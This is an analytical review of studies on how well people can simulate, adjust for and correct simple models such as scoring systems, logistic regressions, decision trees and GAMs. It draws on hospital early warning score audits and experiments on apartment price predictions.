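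Before the experiment, the researchers registered their predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose. The results supported the prediction about time. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a network, so Slack and colleagues doubt that anyone could simulate one under time pressure.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. For decision trees, accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose, but there was no clear trend within the logistic regressions or within the networks. Every network also took more operations than every logistic regression, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a longer calculation from that of using a network. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but they tested only networks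 at that length.

The count is a crude measure of human effort. Multiplying −218 by 0.2 counts as one operation, and so does checking whether a path through a tree has ended, which a person sees at a glance. The count fits the what-if question even less well. Participants spent much less time on that question than on forward simulation, so they were probably not repeating the whole calculation. Slack and colleagues take the shorter time as a sign that people reasoned from their earlier working. For the network, where only 54% answered correctly, it could equally mean that many people gave up and guessed.

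### Arithmetic and understanding

The logistic regressions in this experiment were not scoring systems. In the printed example, the weights are 0.2, −0.09, −0.26, 0 and −0.21, and two of the inputs are −218 and −220. One weight is zero, but the worksheet still has a line for it, so participants gained nothing from the model's sparsity. A doctor using the sleep apnoea score only adds a few small numbers. People would probably do better than 64% with a score like that, but the experiment cannot show how much better. It also cannot separate the benefit of whole-number weights from that of yes-or-no items. That would require testing the same model with whole-number weights and with decimal ones.

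The linear model had surprisingly little advantage over the small network when both came as worksheets. But the network had only three hidden units per layer, unlike the networks in common use, which nobody could work through by hand.

The worksheets may be part of the reason. The final formula, 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)), is unnecessary because its result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is positive. In the printed logistic regression, the total is below −30, so the formula gives a number with more than a dozen zeros after the decimal point. Calculators show such numbers in scientific notation, and a participant unfamiliar with it could mistake the digits at the front for the answer. Anyone who understood logistic regression would have looked at the sign of the total and stopped. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the logistic regression and network tasks.

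Conversely, a participant could fill in every box correctly without noticing that a negative weight lowers the prediction. The two tasks together give a little evidence on how often correct arithmetic went with some grasp of the model. Of the 592 people who simulated the logistic regression correctly, 425 (72%) also got the what-if question right, compared with 337 of 556 (61%) for the network and 594 of 717 (83%) for the tree.

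For Slack and colleagues, a model is interpretable only if people can do both tasks. By that standard, their results favour decision trees over linear models, at least when the linear models have decimal weights. A tree only requires the user to compare two numbers at each branch, which may matter more than the number of steps.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Some steps take people much longer than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* using decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules matched foods or medicines to aliens in various conditions, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules (forward simulation), checked someone else's recommendation, or said whether changing one condition would make a difference.

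In six experiments, the researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition came up. A newly defined concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. The researchers either named it and defined it separately or wrote it out in full each time.

New concepts slowed people most, each adding about six seconds to the time for a correct answer. An extra line added about one second, and an extra term in a rule's output added about two. Repeating a condition in several lines had no clear effect. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept's conditions were written out inside the rule than when the concept was named and defined separately. Lage and colleagues had expected the reverse, since names make the rules shorter. They suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

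Accuracy did not clearly fall with any of these kinds of complexity. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they believe that any difficulty therefore showed up as extra time. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions, and this removed many of the people most likely to make mistakes. Even among those who remained, the odds of a correct answer in the experiments on length were four to five times lower for what-if questions than for forward simulation.

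Lage and colleagues did not test neural networks, but their results may apply to them. A hidden unit, such as u in the small stroke network above, resembles a newly defined concept because the user has to work out its value before going on. If the finding carries over, adding a hidden unit to a model would slow people more than adding another item to a score. A method such as SLIM, which applies the same penalty to every feature, would then account for only part of what makes a model slow to use.

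The layout of a model also matters. According to Lage and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people doing credit scoring preferred decision tables to other kinds of classifier and were more accurate with them. A decision table lists the possible combinations of conditions with the prediction for each, so the user looks up the right entry and does no arithmetic. The sleep apnoea score would fit in a table of 24 entries, one for each kind of patient it distinguishes. Such a table would have avoided the mistake in the written rule for women, but each additional yes-or-no item would double its length. Lage and colleagues also cite an older study, by Subramanian and colleagues (1992), in which people playing games preferred trees to tables.

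Recent work has added little evidence on how linear models compare. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained deep networks to play video games, then trained decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to imitate them. They asked 50 people to work out by hand which move the decision tree would make in four situations. They did not test the linear or logistic regressions on people, leaving that comparison to future research.

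### Early warning scores on hospital wards

Hospitals have used whole-number scores for years, and so have unintentionally tested them on people. To calculate an early warning score, a nurse measures a patient's vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature, gives each one points according to how far it is from normal, and adds up the points. A high total means the nurse should call for help. Each range of values works like a yes-or-no item with a small whole-number weight, so the score is the kind of linear model that Ustun and Rudin's methods produce.

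Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, checked the charts of 200 surgical patients on one ward in Oxford. The early warning score covered five vital signs, and the ward had used it for more than a year. Staff had to raise an alert if any sign got 3 points or the total reached 4. Of 13,079 sets of observations with all five signs measured and all the points filled in, 2,212 (16.9%) contained a mistake in the points, the total or both.

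Even this figure makes the score look easier to work out by hand than it is, because most of the patients were stable. More than half of the sets came from unbroken runs of observations with a total of 0, and only 3% of those sets contained a mistake. Outside these runs, 1,993 of 5,747 sets (35%) were wrong. Nurses made mistakes most often on the first observation after a run of zeros, where 55% of sets were wrong, possibly because they expected another zero.

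The nurse's score still led to the correct decision about whether to raise an alert in 1,798 of the 2,212 faulty sets (81%). Over all the complete sets, the decision was right 97% of the time. But a nurse who never raised an alert would have been right 92% of the time, because few patients needed one. Among the 994 complete sets that should have led to an alert, nurses recorded a score too low to trigger it in 298 (30%).

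Other hospitals have found similar or higher error rates. *Modified Early Warning Scores* (Edwards, McKay and Van Leuvan, 2010) compared 9,672 scores from four wards with a computer's calculation and found that 36% were wrong. Of these, 86% were too low, which makes a late response more likely. *A single-centre audit of early warning scores and medical emergency team activation* (Cook, Biggs and colleagues) examined admissions to a New Zealand hospital in 2022 and 2023. Staff had correctly calculated and documented 75.8% of the scores. The nurses' totals were 0.19 points too low on average, but individual totals could be more than three points too high or too low.

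Most of the mistakes are made in assigning points, before any adding. In Edwards and colleagues' data, 70% of the faulty scores had wrong points added correctly, 20% had the right points added wrongly, and 10% had both mistakes. On Clifton and colleagues' ward, only 98 sets, fewer than 1% of the complete sets, had the right points and the wrong total. Clifton and colleagues write that the two kinds of mistake were about equally common, but that is because they counted a total as wrong whenever it differed from the fully correct one, so wrong points usually produced a wrong total as well.

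This weakens one argument for whole-number weights, which is that they make adding easier. The nurses on these wards had more trouble finding the range that a measurement belonged to than adding the points, and a model with decimal weights and the same ranges would pose the same problem. Scores with yes-or-no items may avoid much of it, since checking whether a patient is female or has a diagnosis of hypertension doesn't require a table of ranges.

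Results for SAPS II, the intensive care score, are similar. In *Critical Care Nurses Inadequately Assess SAPS II Scores of Very Ill Patients*, nurses tended to overestimate low scores and underestimate high ones. They made the most mistakes with heart rate and blood pressure, although these seem simple to read. One explanation the researchers offer is that SAPS II divides these two measurements into more ranges than most of the others.

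A wrong total does not necessarily mean that a nurse misunderstood the score. Clifton and colleagues noticed that when a nurse wrongly recorded a score below the alert level, the next set of observations called for no alert 73% of the time, compared with 46% after a correct alert. They infer that nurses sense improvement or decline before it shows in the score, and let this affect the points they assign. A nurse who does so would fail a test of forward simulation, but their judgment of the patient might be more accurate than the score.

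A simpler explanation is that a small mistake can change the decision only if the correct total is close to the alert level, and patients close to that level are more likely to be below it next time, whatever the nurse thinks. Clifton and colleagues would have had to compare patients with the same correct total to rule this out.

People still make mistakes in classroom exercises, where there is no real patient to influence them. Prytherch, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Calculating early warning scores*, had participants chart given vital signs and find the score, 84 times on paper and 84 times with a handheld computer that calculated it. On paper, 29% of the scores were wrong or incomplete, and 14% would have led to the wrong clinical action. With the computer, these figures fell to 10% and 5%, and the average time fell from 68 seconds to 43. The remaining mistakes must have come mainly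 from entering the measurements.

These studies measure how often people misuse a score. They don't compare the score with another kind of model, or show whether nurses could explain it or would notice when it was misleading. But they make it doubtful that a short list of small whole numbers is enough for reliable calculation by hand, even among trained staff who use the same score every day. Cook and colleagues conclude that hospitals should automate the calculation. A hospital that does so no longer needs whole-number weights to make the arithmetic easier, since a computer adds decimals just as easily.

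## Predicting how a change in the input changes the output

A hospital computer can add up a score without mistakes, but patients and doctors may still want to know how the result would change if one item changed. In their what-if question, Slack and colleagues asked only whether the answer would switch between yes and no. When a model predicts a probability, people also want to know how much the probability would change. The weights of a logistic model do not show this directly, even when they are whole numbers.

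### Why one point is not a fixed amount of risk

If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), so a risk of 25% means odds of 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. A logistic model sums the weighted features to get the natural logarithm of the odds. Raising a feature with weight w by one unit adds w to that logarithm, which multiplies the odds by eʷ. That factor is the same for everyone, but the change in probability depends on the person's starting probability.

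*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two invented people, Alice and Bob. A logistic regression estimates their risk of a bad outcome and labels anyone with a risk of 0.5 or more high-risk. If a feature with a weight of 1.61 rises by one unit, each person's odds of the bad outcome grow about fivefold, because e to the power 1.61 is about 5.

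| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Odds before | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Odds after | 0.556 | 1.667 |
| Risk after | 0.357 | 0.625 |

Neither Alice nor Bob could have predicted from the weight alone how much their risk would rise or whether they would become high-risk. Alice's risk rises by 26 percentage points and she stays low-risk, while Bob's rises by 37.5 points and he becomes high-risk.

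A small weight w changes a predicted risk p by roughly w × p × (1 − p), which is largest when the risk is 50%. A weight of 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points at a risk of 50% and 0.9 points at a risk of 10%. The approximation is inaccurate for larger weights. For Alice, it gives a rise of 14 points, little more than half the true figure.

Whole-number weights leave the problem as it was. Suppose a scoring system converts its total s into a risk by the formula 1/(1 + e⁴⁻ˢ):

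| Score | Risk | Rise from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3 percentage points |
| 1 | 5% | 7 |
| 2 | 12% | 15 |
| 3 | 27% | 23 |
| 4 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | 73% | 15 |
| 6 | 88% | 7 |
| 7 | 95% | |

One more point on the score can raise the risk by anywhere from 3 to 23 percentage points. For example, one point raises the risk from 5% to 12% and the next raises it to 27%, though someone who had seen only the first increase might reasonably expect 19%.

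At the low end of the table, each point multiplies the risk by a nearly constant factor, because the odds and probability of a rare event are almost equal. The factor is 2.6 for the first point and 2.5 for the second, but it falls to 1.5 by the fifth. CHADS₂ covers mostly low risks, so a doctor can remember that each point raises the stroke rate by about half, but there is no such rule for a score that predicts a common outcome.

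### How far a printed table of risks helps

A user who knows the total and has the table can answer the what-if question by looking up two rows and subtracting, without calculating an exponential.

Whole-number weights help because they keep the table short. Five yes-or-no items with unrelated decimal weights can produce 32 different totals, and a model that takes exact measurements can produce arbitrarily many. With small whole-number weights, many combinations of answers share a total, so eight rows may be enough for the five items.

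Someone who knows the points for an item but not the total score can't use the table to find exactly how much risk the item adds. For example, a patient might read in a leaflet that high blood pressure counts for one point. If the patient asks how much risk that adds, the answer can only be a range unless somebody first works out the rest of the score. General statements about a feature's effect have the same limitation, including those a doctor might use to decide which risk factor deserves most attention across a clinic.

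### Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line

Dervovic and colleagues propose changing the model so that its weights add up in probabilities. They take a trained logistic model with total t and replace the logistic formula with

risk = ½ + t/5.2

setting any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. They prove that this is the closest approximation to the logistic curve, in squared error, that three straight pieces can give. The model needs no retraining, since every weight is simply divided by 5.2.

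The weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so one more unit of the feature adds 31 percentage points to both Alice's and Bob's risk. Dervovic and colleagues add this to the original risks and get 0.41 for Alice and 0.56 for Bob. Strictly, the conversion also changes the original risks, to 0.08 for Alice and 0.29 for Bob, so the new risks are 0.39 and 0.60. Either way, Alice stays low-risk and Bob becomes high-risk.

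The linearised model turns risks below about 7% into 0 and risks above about 93% into 1. If a logistic model gave risks like the stroke rates in the CHADS₂ table, its linearised version would give every patient with a score from 0 to 3 a risk of 0. It also misses the effects of input changes within these ranges. Raising a person's log-odds by 1.61 takes a risk of 1% to nearly 5%, but the linearised model gives 0 both before and after the change.

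How much this matters depends on the data. On credit and bankruptcy datasets, linearising a model typically lowered its AUC by no more than 0.003, so it still ranked people almost as well. But on data from the lender Lending Club, at least 80% of the predictions from two of the linearised models were exactly 0 or 1. Borrowers with those predictions would often learn nothing from trying a small change in the input. Dervovic and colleagues accept that the method may be unsuitable where the difference between, say, 97% and 99.99% is important.

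### Can specialists estimate the change?

To test the linearised model on people, Dervovic and colleagues sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their firm, JPMorgan. Taking part was voluntary, and 46 people responded. The analysis covers the 36 who completed the training examples and answered more than 35% of the test scenarios.

Each of the six scenarios showed two models with two features each. Model B was a logistic regression and Model A its linearised version, though respondents were not told which was which. They saw the weights, an input, both outputs, and a change to one feature. They then said whether each model's output would rise or fall and by how much, choosing the amount from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't know".

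In one scenario, the first feature rises by 3.455. Its weight in Model A is 0.058, so the right answer is 3.455 × 0.058 = 0.20. In Model B the weight is 0.301, and the same multiplication gives 1.04, which is larger than any option on the list. The respondent has to notice that 1.04 is a change in log-odds, add it to the log-odds of the given output, 0.088, and convert the sum back to get a new output of 0.214. The output therefore rises by about 0.1, which is the right answer.

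Respondents predicted both the direction and the size of the change better with the linearised model than with the logistic regression. The 95% confidence interval for the linearised model's advantage was 3 to 16 percentage points for direction and 23 to 50 points for size. Most answers about size were correct for the linearised model. For the logistic regression, the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few were correct. Most respondents still said afterwards that neither model was easier to use.

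The result on size is large enough to take seriously despite the small sample. The participants were people who work with such models, and the models had only two features, so members of the public are unlikely to do better with the same information.

But Dervovic and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their data support when they say that skilled people cannot reliably reproduce what a small logistic regression does. They deliberately withheld the kind of model, so even respondents who knew the logistic formula had to guess that it applied. The survey allowed calculators but suggested relying on intuition over lengthy calculation. It shows that people misread log-odds weights at a glance, but not whether they would still do so with the formula or a table of risks in front of them, since it gave them neither.

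The smaller advantage on direction is harder to explain. Dividing every weight by 5.2 never changes its sign, so respondents could use the same reasoning for both models and should have been right equally often. Part of the gap may come from the layout, since Model A was always the linearised one and the survey asked about it first. Respondents who were unsure about Model B may also have lost confidence in the simple rule.

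### Weights against curves

What-if questions can be hard even when log-odds aren't involved. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) used models that predict house prices, so participants never had to convert anything into a probability. They compared a sparse linear model with a generalised additive model, which replaces each feature's weight with a curve. To make a prediction, the user reads the height of each curve at the feature's value and adds up the heights. Their own method, COGAM, uses curves for some features and weights for others, and drops the rest.

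The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Of the 1,858 people who started, only 398 passed a test of reading graphs. Each participant saw one of the three models, with weights drawn as markers on a bar-like chart and curves as line graphs. They studied the charts for as long as they liked, then tried to redraw them from memory. Afterwards, they were shown the charts again and answered questions about how much the price would change if a given factor changed from a to b.

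Participants spent less time studying the sparse linear model and the hybrid than the full set of curves, and recalled them more accurately. But on the what-if questions, they made the largest errors with the sparse linear model, smaller errors with the hybrid and the smallest with the curves.

The participants' comments suggest why. They could read two heights off a curve and compare them, but with a weight they had to find the size of the change and multiply. One participant complained that this left much of the maths to the user. Another found negative weights confusing, because an "increase" in the factor then meant a fall in price.

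Abdul and colleagues changed the model and the chart together, so their experiment does not show that people understand curved relationships better than straight ones. A linear model can also be drawn as a set of straight-line graphs, and users could read the heights off them in the same way. The multiplication problem would affect the logistic regressions that Slack and colleagues tested, but it does not affect scoring systems with yes-or-no items.

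The study does separate reading effort from the ability to answer what-if questions, though researchers often treat the two as one. People gave the best what-if answers with the charts that took longest to study, so simplifying the model to save reading time would have made those answers worse. Abdul and colleagues estimate the effort of reading a curve (its "cognitive load") partly by counting the sections between its peaks and troughs. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, likewise count peaks and troughs when they study how demanding such plots seem to readers.

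### When one feature's effect depends on another

A generalised additive model cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A common remedy is to add a term for each important pair of features and draw it as a heatmap, a grid whose colours stand for numbers. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead proposes drawing several curves for the same feature, each labelled with the condition under which it applies.

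The main example predicts hourly bike rentals. The plot for the hour of the day has one curve for working days and one for days off. Moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 rentals on a working day, because the morning commute has ended, and raises it by 134 on a day off. In the model with heatmaps, the same move on a working day can lower the prediction by about 257 to 430, depending on the other features.

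The curves do not always give an exact answer. The effect of temperature in this model changes between 6 am and 7 am, so moving the hour across that point also switches the temperature curve. A dotted line and an arrow on the plot show that the prediction will rise by more than the hour's own curve indicates. The extra rise can be anywhere from 36 to 334 rentals.

In the accompanying online study, 25 people answered questions about the effect of the hour, first with the conditional curves and then with the heatmaps. Thirteen of them rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. The whole group answered 54% of the questions correctly with the curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The difference came mainly from a question about how many hours it takes for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals, which 40% got right with the curves and 12% with the heatmaps. On the other question, 68% were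 right with the curves and 56% with the heatmaps.

With 25 people and two questions, these percentages represent 27 correct answers against 17. The participants had practised on five questions about conditional curves with a simpler model, but had no practice with heatmaps. The order was the same for everyone. The advantage is probably real, since it was larger among the experts, who should have needed the practice least, but its size is very uncertain.

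The study did not include a linear model or a deep network, but it suggests that a few interactions need not make a model's output hard to predict if the explanation lists them as separate cases. For example, an explanation of the small stroke network described earlier could say that hypertension adds 2 to the log-odds from the age of 75 and nothing before. For a network with thousands of hidden units, the list of cases would be far too long to read. Conditional curves also have the log-odds problem whenever the model predicts a probability instead of a quantity such as rentals.

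### How people combine several cues

If people naturally combine information by adding, they should find additive models easier to predict. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) cite much evidence that people tend to add when they make deliberate judgements from several cues, considering the cues one at a time. In their own research on combining risks, people used additive shortcuts even when they should have multiplied. The shortcuts were surprisingly accurate, but people consistently combined the risks correctly only when the problem was framed as addition.

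Adding the risks of independent events gives a good estimate of the chance that at least one happens, as long as the risks are small. If two events have risks of 10% and 20%, the correct chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, and adding gives 30%. With risks of 40% and 50%, the correct chance is 70%, but adding gives 90%.

Juslin and colleagues' result about framing partly supports scoring systems. A list of points frames the problem as addition, which suits people. Converting the total into a risk does not suit them, but they can look the risk up in a table. They go wrong if they add the risks as they added the points. The linearised model avoids this error by making addition correct for probabilities too, at least away from 0 and 1. The result therefore supports both approaches and doesn't show which is better.

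How cues are presented may affect how much people rely on adding them up. Collsiöö, Juslin and colleagues, in *Unpacking cognitive processes in additive and non-additive multiple-cue tasks*, found in two experiments that people relied on addition more when the cues were numbers than when they were words. Where adding does not work, people may use memories of similar cases instead. Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2008), in *Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making*, describe this as a back-up system and ask how readily people switch to it without prompting. People trying to predict a black-box model with many interactions may have little besides such memories to rely on.

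However, people do not always add. In *The dilution effect and information integration in perceptual decision making*, participants judged whether faces resembled the head of a family. Their judgements fitted a mixture of ideal combination and averaging, and showed a dilution effect, in which weak evidence reduces the effect of strong evidence that it should reinforce. Someone who averaged the points in CHADS₂ would make the same mistake. An earlier stroke counts 2 and hypertension 1, so a patient with both should score 3. Averaging gives 1.5, which is lower than the score for the stroke alone, as if hypertension made a second stroke less likely.

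All these experiments concern people's own judgements, which may differ from their predictions of a model whose weights they can see. They also provide more evidence about whether people add cues together than about whether people treat each cue's effect as a straight line. In *Information integration in multiple-cue judgments*, Slovic and Brehmer (1980) tested whether people combining several cues simplify the task by treating curved relationships as straight. Their three experiments did not support this idea, and Abdul and colleagues' good results with curves are consistent with that finding. A scoring system can approximate a curve by giving different points to different ranges of a measurement, as early warning scores do for heart rate, but finding the right range was the step nurses most often got wrong.

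## Following and correcting a visible linear model

A sparse model leaves out most of what its user knows about a case, so the user has to judge when to follow or override it. Decision researchers call this the broken leg problem, after a story in which a model predicts very accurately whether somebody will go to the cinema each week. Anyone who knows that the person has a broken leg should ignore the prediction. The sleep apnoea score is a real example, because the doctor also has the patient's medical records and the 28 features that SLIM dropped.

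Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people make this judgement better when they can see a linear model's weights (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018; final version 2021). They recruited 3,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for four experiments. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so readers can tell which results they predicted and which patterns they found afterwards.

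### Two models that give the same prices

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. For each apartment they saw eight features: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers fitted a linear model to sales from 2013 to 2015, using only the two most predictive features, and rounded its weights:

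price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Rounding moved each weight by at most a quarter of its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty), so it should have reduced accuracy only slightly. The rounded model resembles a scoring system, except that the user has to multiply and the numbers are large.

The researchers built a second model by keeping these three numbers and fitting weights for the other six features. Both models explain 82% of the variation in prices. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and the researchers picked ordinary apartments for which the two rounded predictions agreed. For example, the models give $1,015,000 and $957,560 for a 925-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, and both round to $1.0 million.

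The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features and was presented as either clear or a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, and the predictions were the same in all four groups with a model, so any difference between those groups must come from what participants saw or heard about the model.

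The 1,250 participants in experiment 1 first studied ten apartments, each shown with the model's prediction and the actual sale price. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments were unusual. Apartment 11, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at $1.5 million, because each bathroom adds $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms. Apartment 12 has no true price, but the researchers were confident that the models had overpriced it.

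### What the experiments measured

If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at that prediction, and p the participant's own estimate of the price, then:

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − p|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, regardless of which number is larger. If the model prices apartment 12 at $1.5 million, someone who guesses that the model will price it at $1.3 million, and then gives their own estimate of $1.2 million, has a simulation error of $200,000 and a deviation of $300,000.

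For ordinary apartments, the researchers usually consider a small deviation from the model good, because the model was more accurate than the participants on average. For unusual apartments, they treat a large deviation as a sign that the participant detected and corrected the model's mistake, though not necessarily that the participant knew why the model had made it.

Experiment 3 added a measure from research on advice. If p₁ is a participant's estimate before seeing the model's prediction and p₂ the estimate afterwards, then:

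weight of advice = |p₂ − p₁| ÷ |m − p₁|

A participant who first estimates $1.0 million, sees the model predict $1.5 million, and then revises the estimate to $1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the prediction and 1 if they adopt it completely. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, so the researchers left those cases out.

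Deviation and weight of advice can mislead because neither measures direction. Someone who prices apartment 12 at $1.8 million has the same deviation as someone who prices it at $1.2 million, but has made the model's mistake worse.

### Simulating and following the model

These are the averages from experiment 1. The first three rows cover the ten ordinary apartments.

| | Clear, 2 features | Clear, 8 features | Black box, 2 features | Black box, 8 features |
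|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Deviation | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
| Error against sale price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |
| Price given to apartment 12 | $1.48m | $1.38m | $1.36m | $1.25m |

As the researchers had predicted, participants simulated the clear two-feature model best. Their guesses were still off by $132,000 on average, even though two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction would have given almost exactly the right answer. Many of them must have estimated instead of calculating.

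People who saw eight weights made larger errors than people who saw none. The researchers had not predicted this, but it happened again in experiment 2, which repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, to match typical American ones. In experiment 2, the average simulation error was $12,000 with two visible weights and $26,000 with eight, compared with $20,000 and $22,000 for the corresponding black boxes. The eight-weight formula was too long to work out mentally, and seeing it may have led people to pay less attention to the ten examples, from which people with a black box could still generalise.

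This is good evidence that sparsity helps people, at least in forward simulation. Both models were linear and had rounded weights, but seeing the weights helped when there were two and seems to have done harm when there were eight.

Contrary to the second prediction, people did not follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black-box model with eight features. Their estimates differed from the model's predictions by an average of $155,000 with the clear model and $151,000 with the black box, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The results are precise enough that an advantage of more than about $10,000 for the clear model is unlikely. Experiment 2 gave the same result. Participants in experiment 1 said they were slightly more confident in the clear model, but their estimates did not reflect this.

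Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was wrong by about $180,000 on average, while participants who had its help were wrong by well over $230,000 and those without a model by $331,000. The model therefore helped in all four presentations, and showing its weights did not make it more helpful.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

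For apartment 12, the researchers preregistered only that the groups would differ, because they thought understanding the model might help people correct it but might also make them more inclined to believe it. They privately expected visible weights to help.

Instead, participants who saw the weights deviated less from the inflated price (p = 0.003). The researchers predicted this direction before experiment 2, and the result confirmed it (p < 0.001), so experiment 2 is the stronger evidence. The average prices in experiment 2 were $146,000 and $136,000 with visible weights, and $132,000 and $122,000 with hidden ones.

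The effect is real but modest. The test statistics imply that the average deviation from the model's figure differed by roughly $37,000 in experiment 1, about a fifth of the standard deviation among participants. In experiment 2 the difference was about $7,000, or $70,000 at New York prices. The average prices differ by more than this, probably because some people priced the apartment above the model's figure, which also counts as deviation.

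On apartment 11, deviation did not clearly differ between clear and black-box presentations in either experiment. Because this apartment has a sale price, the researchers could also measure the error in people's estimates. Visible weights increased that error in both experiments (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). The researchers had registered this analysis in advance but had not predicted its result. Participants with no model came closest to the sale price.

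### Asking for a price before showing the model

In experiment 3, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model and its prediction next to their own first estimate, and gave a final price for each. Unlike participants in the earlier experiments, they did not have to guess the model's output.

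The researchers first tried a simpler version, in which people gave both estimates for one apartment before moving on to the next. They dropped it because participants who saw two weights soon gave first estimates close to the model's prediction, which they had not yet seen. These participants had presumably learned what the model added for a bathroom or a square foot and applied it themselves. This undermined the measure of how much people followed the model's advice, but it shows that people can quickly learn a small linear model from its weights.

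The registered comparison again found no significant difference in how closely people followed the two models. Weight of advice was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black-box model (p = 0.2). A fifth group saw the same display as the group with the eight-feature black box, but was told that the predictions came from a human expert. Their weight of advice was 0.61.

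When the groups are pooled, as in the appendix, participants who saw the model's weights followed it more than those who didn't. Weight of advice was 0.64 in both clear groups, against 0.55 and 0.60 in the black-box groups, and this difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). In experiment 1, the same kind of comparison showed that participants who saw the weights deviated slightly more from the model on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). The researchers had not registered either comparison. Together they suggest that visible weights do affect how closely people follow a model, but that the direction of the effect depends on the procedure.

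Experiment 3 did not replicate the earlier result for the unusual apartments. People who could see the weights corrected the model about as much as people who couldn't (p = 0.34 for apartment 11 and p = 0.85 for apartment 12).

### Warning people about the odd apartment

Experiment 4, with 800 new participants, returned to the original procedure but did not ask participants to guess the model's prediction. It used only the two-feature model, clear or black-box, and two invented apartments that each had one bedroom and three bathrooms. One was apartment 12 and the other had only 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account.

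| Average price given | Clear | Black box | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.5m |
| 726 square feet, warning | $1.27m | $1.27m | $1.5m |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03m | $0.92m | $1.1m |
| 350 square feet, warning | $0.89m | $0.84m | $1.1m |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, for both apartments (p < 0.001). This time, pricing an apartment above the model's figure no longer counted as a correction. The warning lowered everyone's estimates. Among people who were warned, the researchers found no significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who saw a black box (p = 0.996 for the larger apartment and p = 0.10 for the smaller).

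The warning removed the gap for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, the gap fell from $110,000 to $50,000, which is less convincing. The paper does not report a test of whether the gap itself shrank. A rough calculation from the printed averages and test statistics gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the larger apartment and 0.17 for the smaller. The data and code are public, so anyone could run the exact test.

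### Do overload and anchoring explain the results?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes. One is information overload, where people fail to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms because there are so many numbers on the screen. They mean a failure of visual attention, not the load on working memory that Abdul and colleagues discuss. The other is anchoring, the tendency of people to stay close to a number they have just seen.

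In experiments 1 and 2, participants gave their final price with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. People who saw two weights guessed the inflated prediction more accurately, which gave them a higher anchor. People with a black box guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout. In experiment 3, the number on the screen was the participant's own first price, and everyone had already looked at each apartment without weights to distract them. These two changes would explain why the difference disappeared.

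The researchers worked out this account after the first three experiments and designed the fourth to test it. In their registered hypotheses for experiment 4, they predicted that the groups would differ but not how.

Anchoring on one's own guess explains little of the gap between the clear and black-box versions of the two-feature model. For apartment 12, that gap was $120,000 in experiment 1, where participants made the guess, and $110,000 in experiment 4, where they didn't. The experiments differ in other ways, including length, but the gap should have fallen by much more if the guess had been important.

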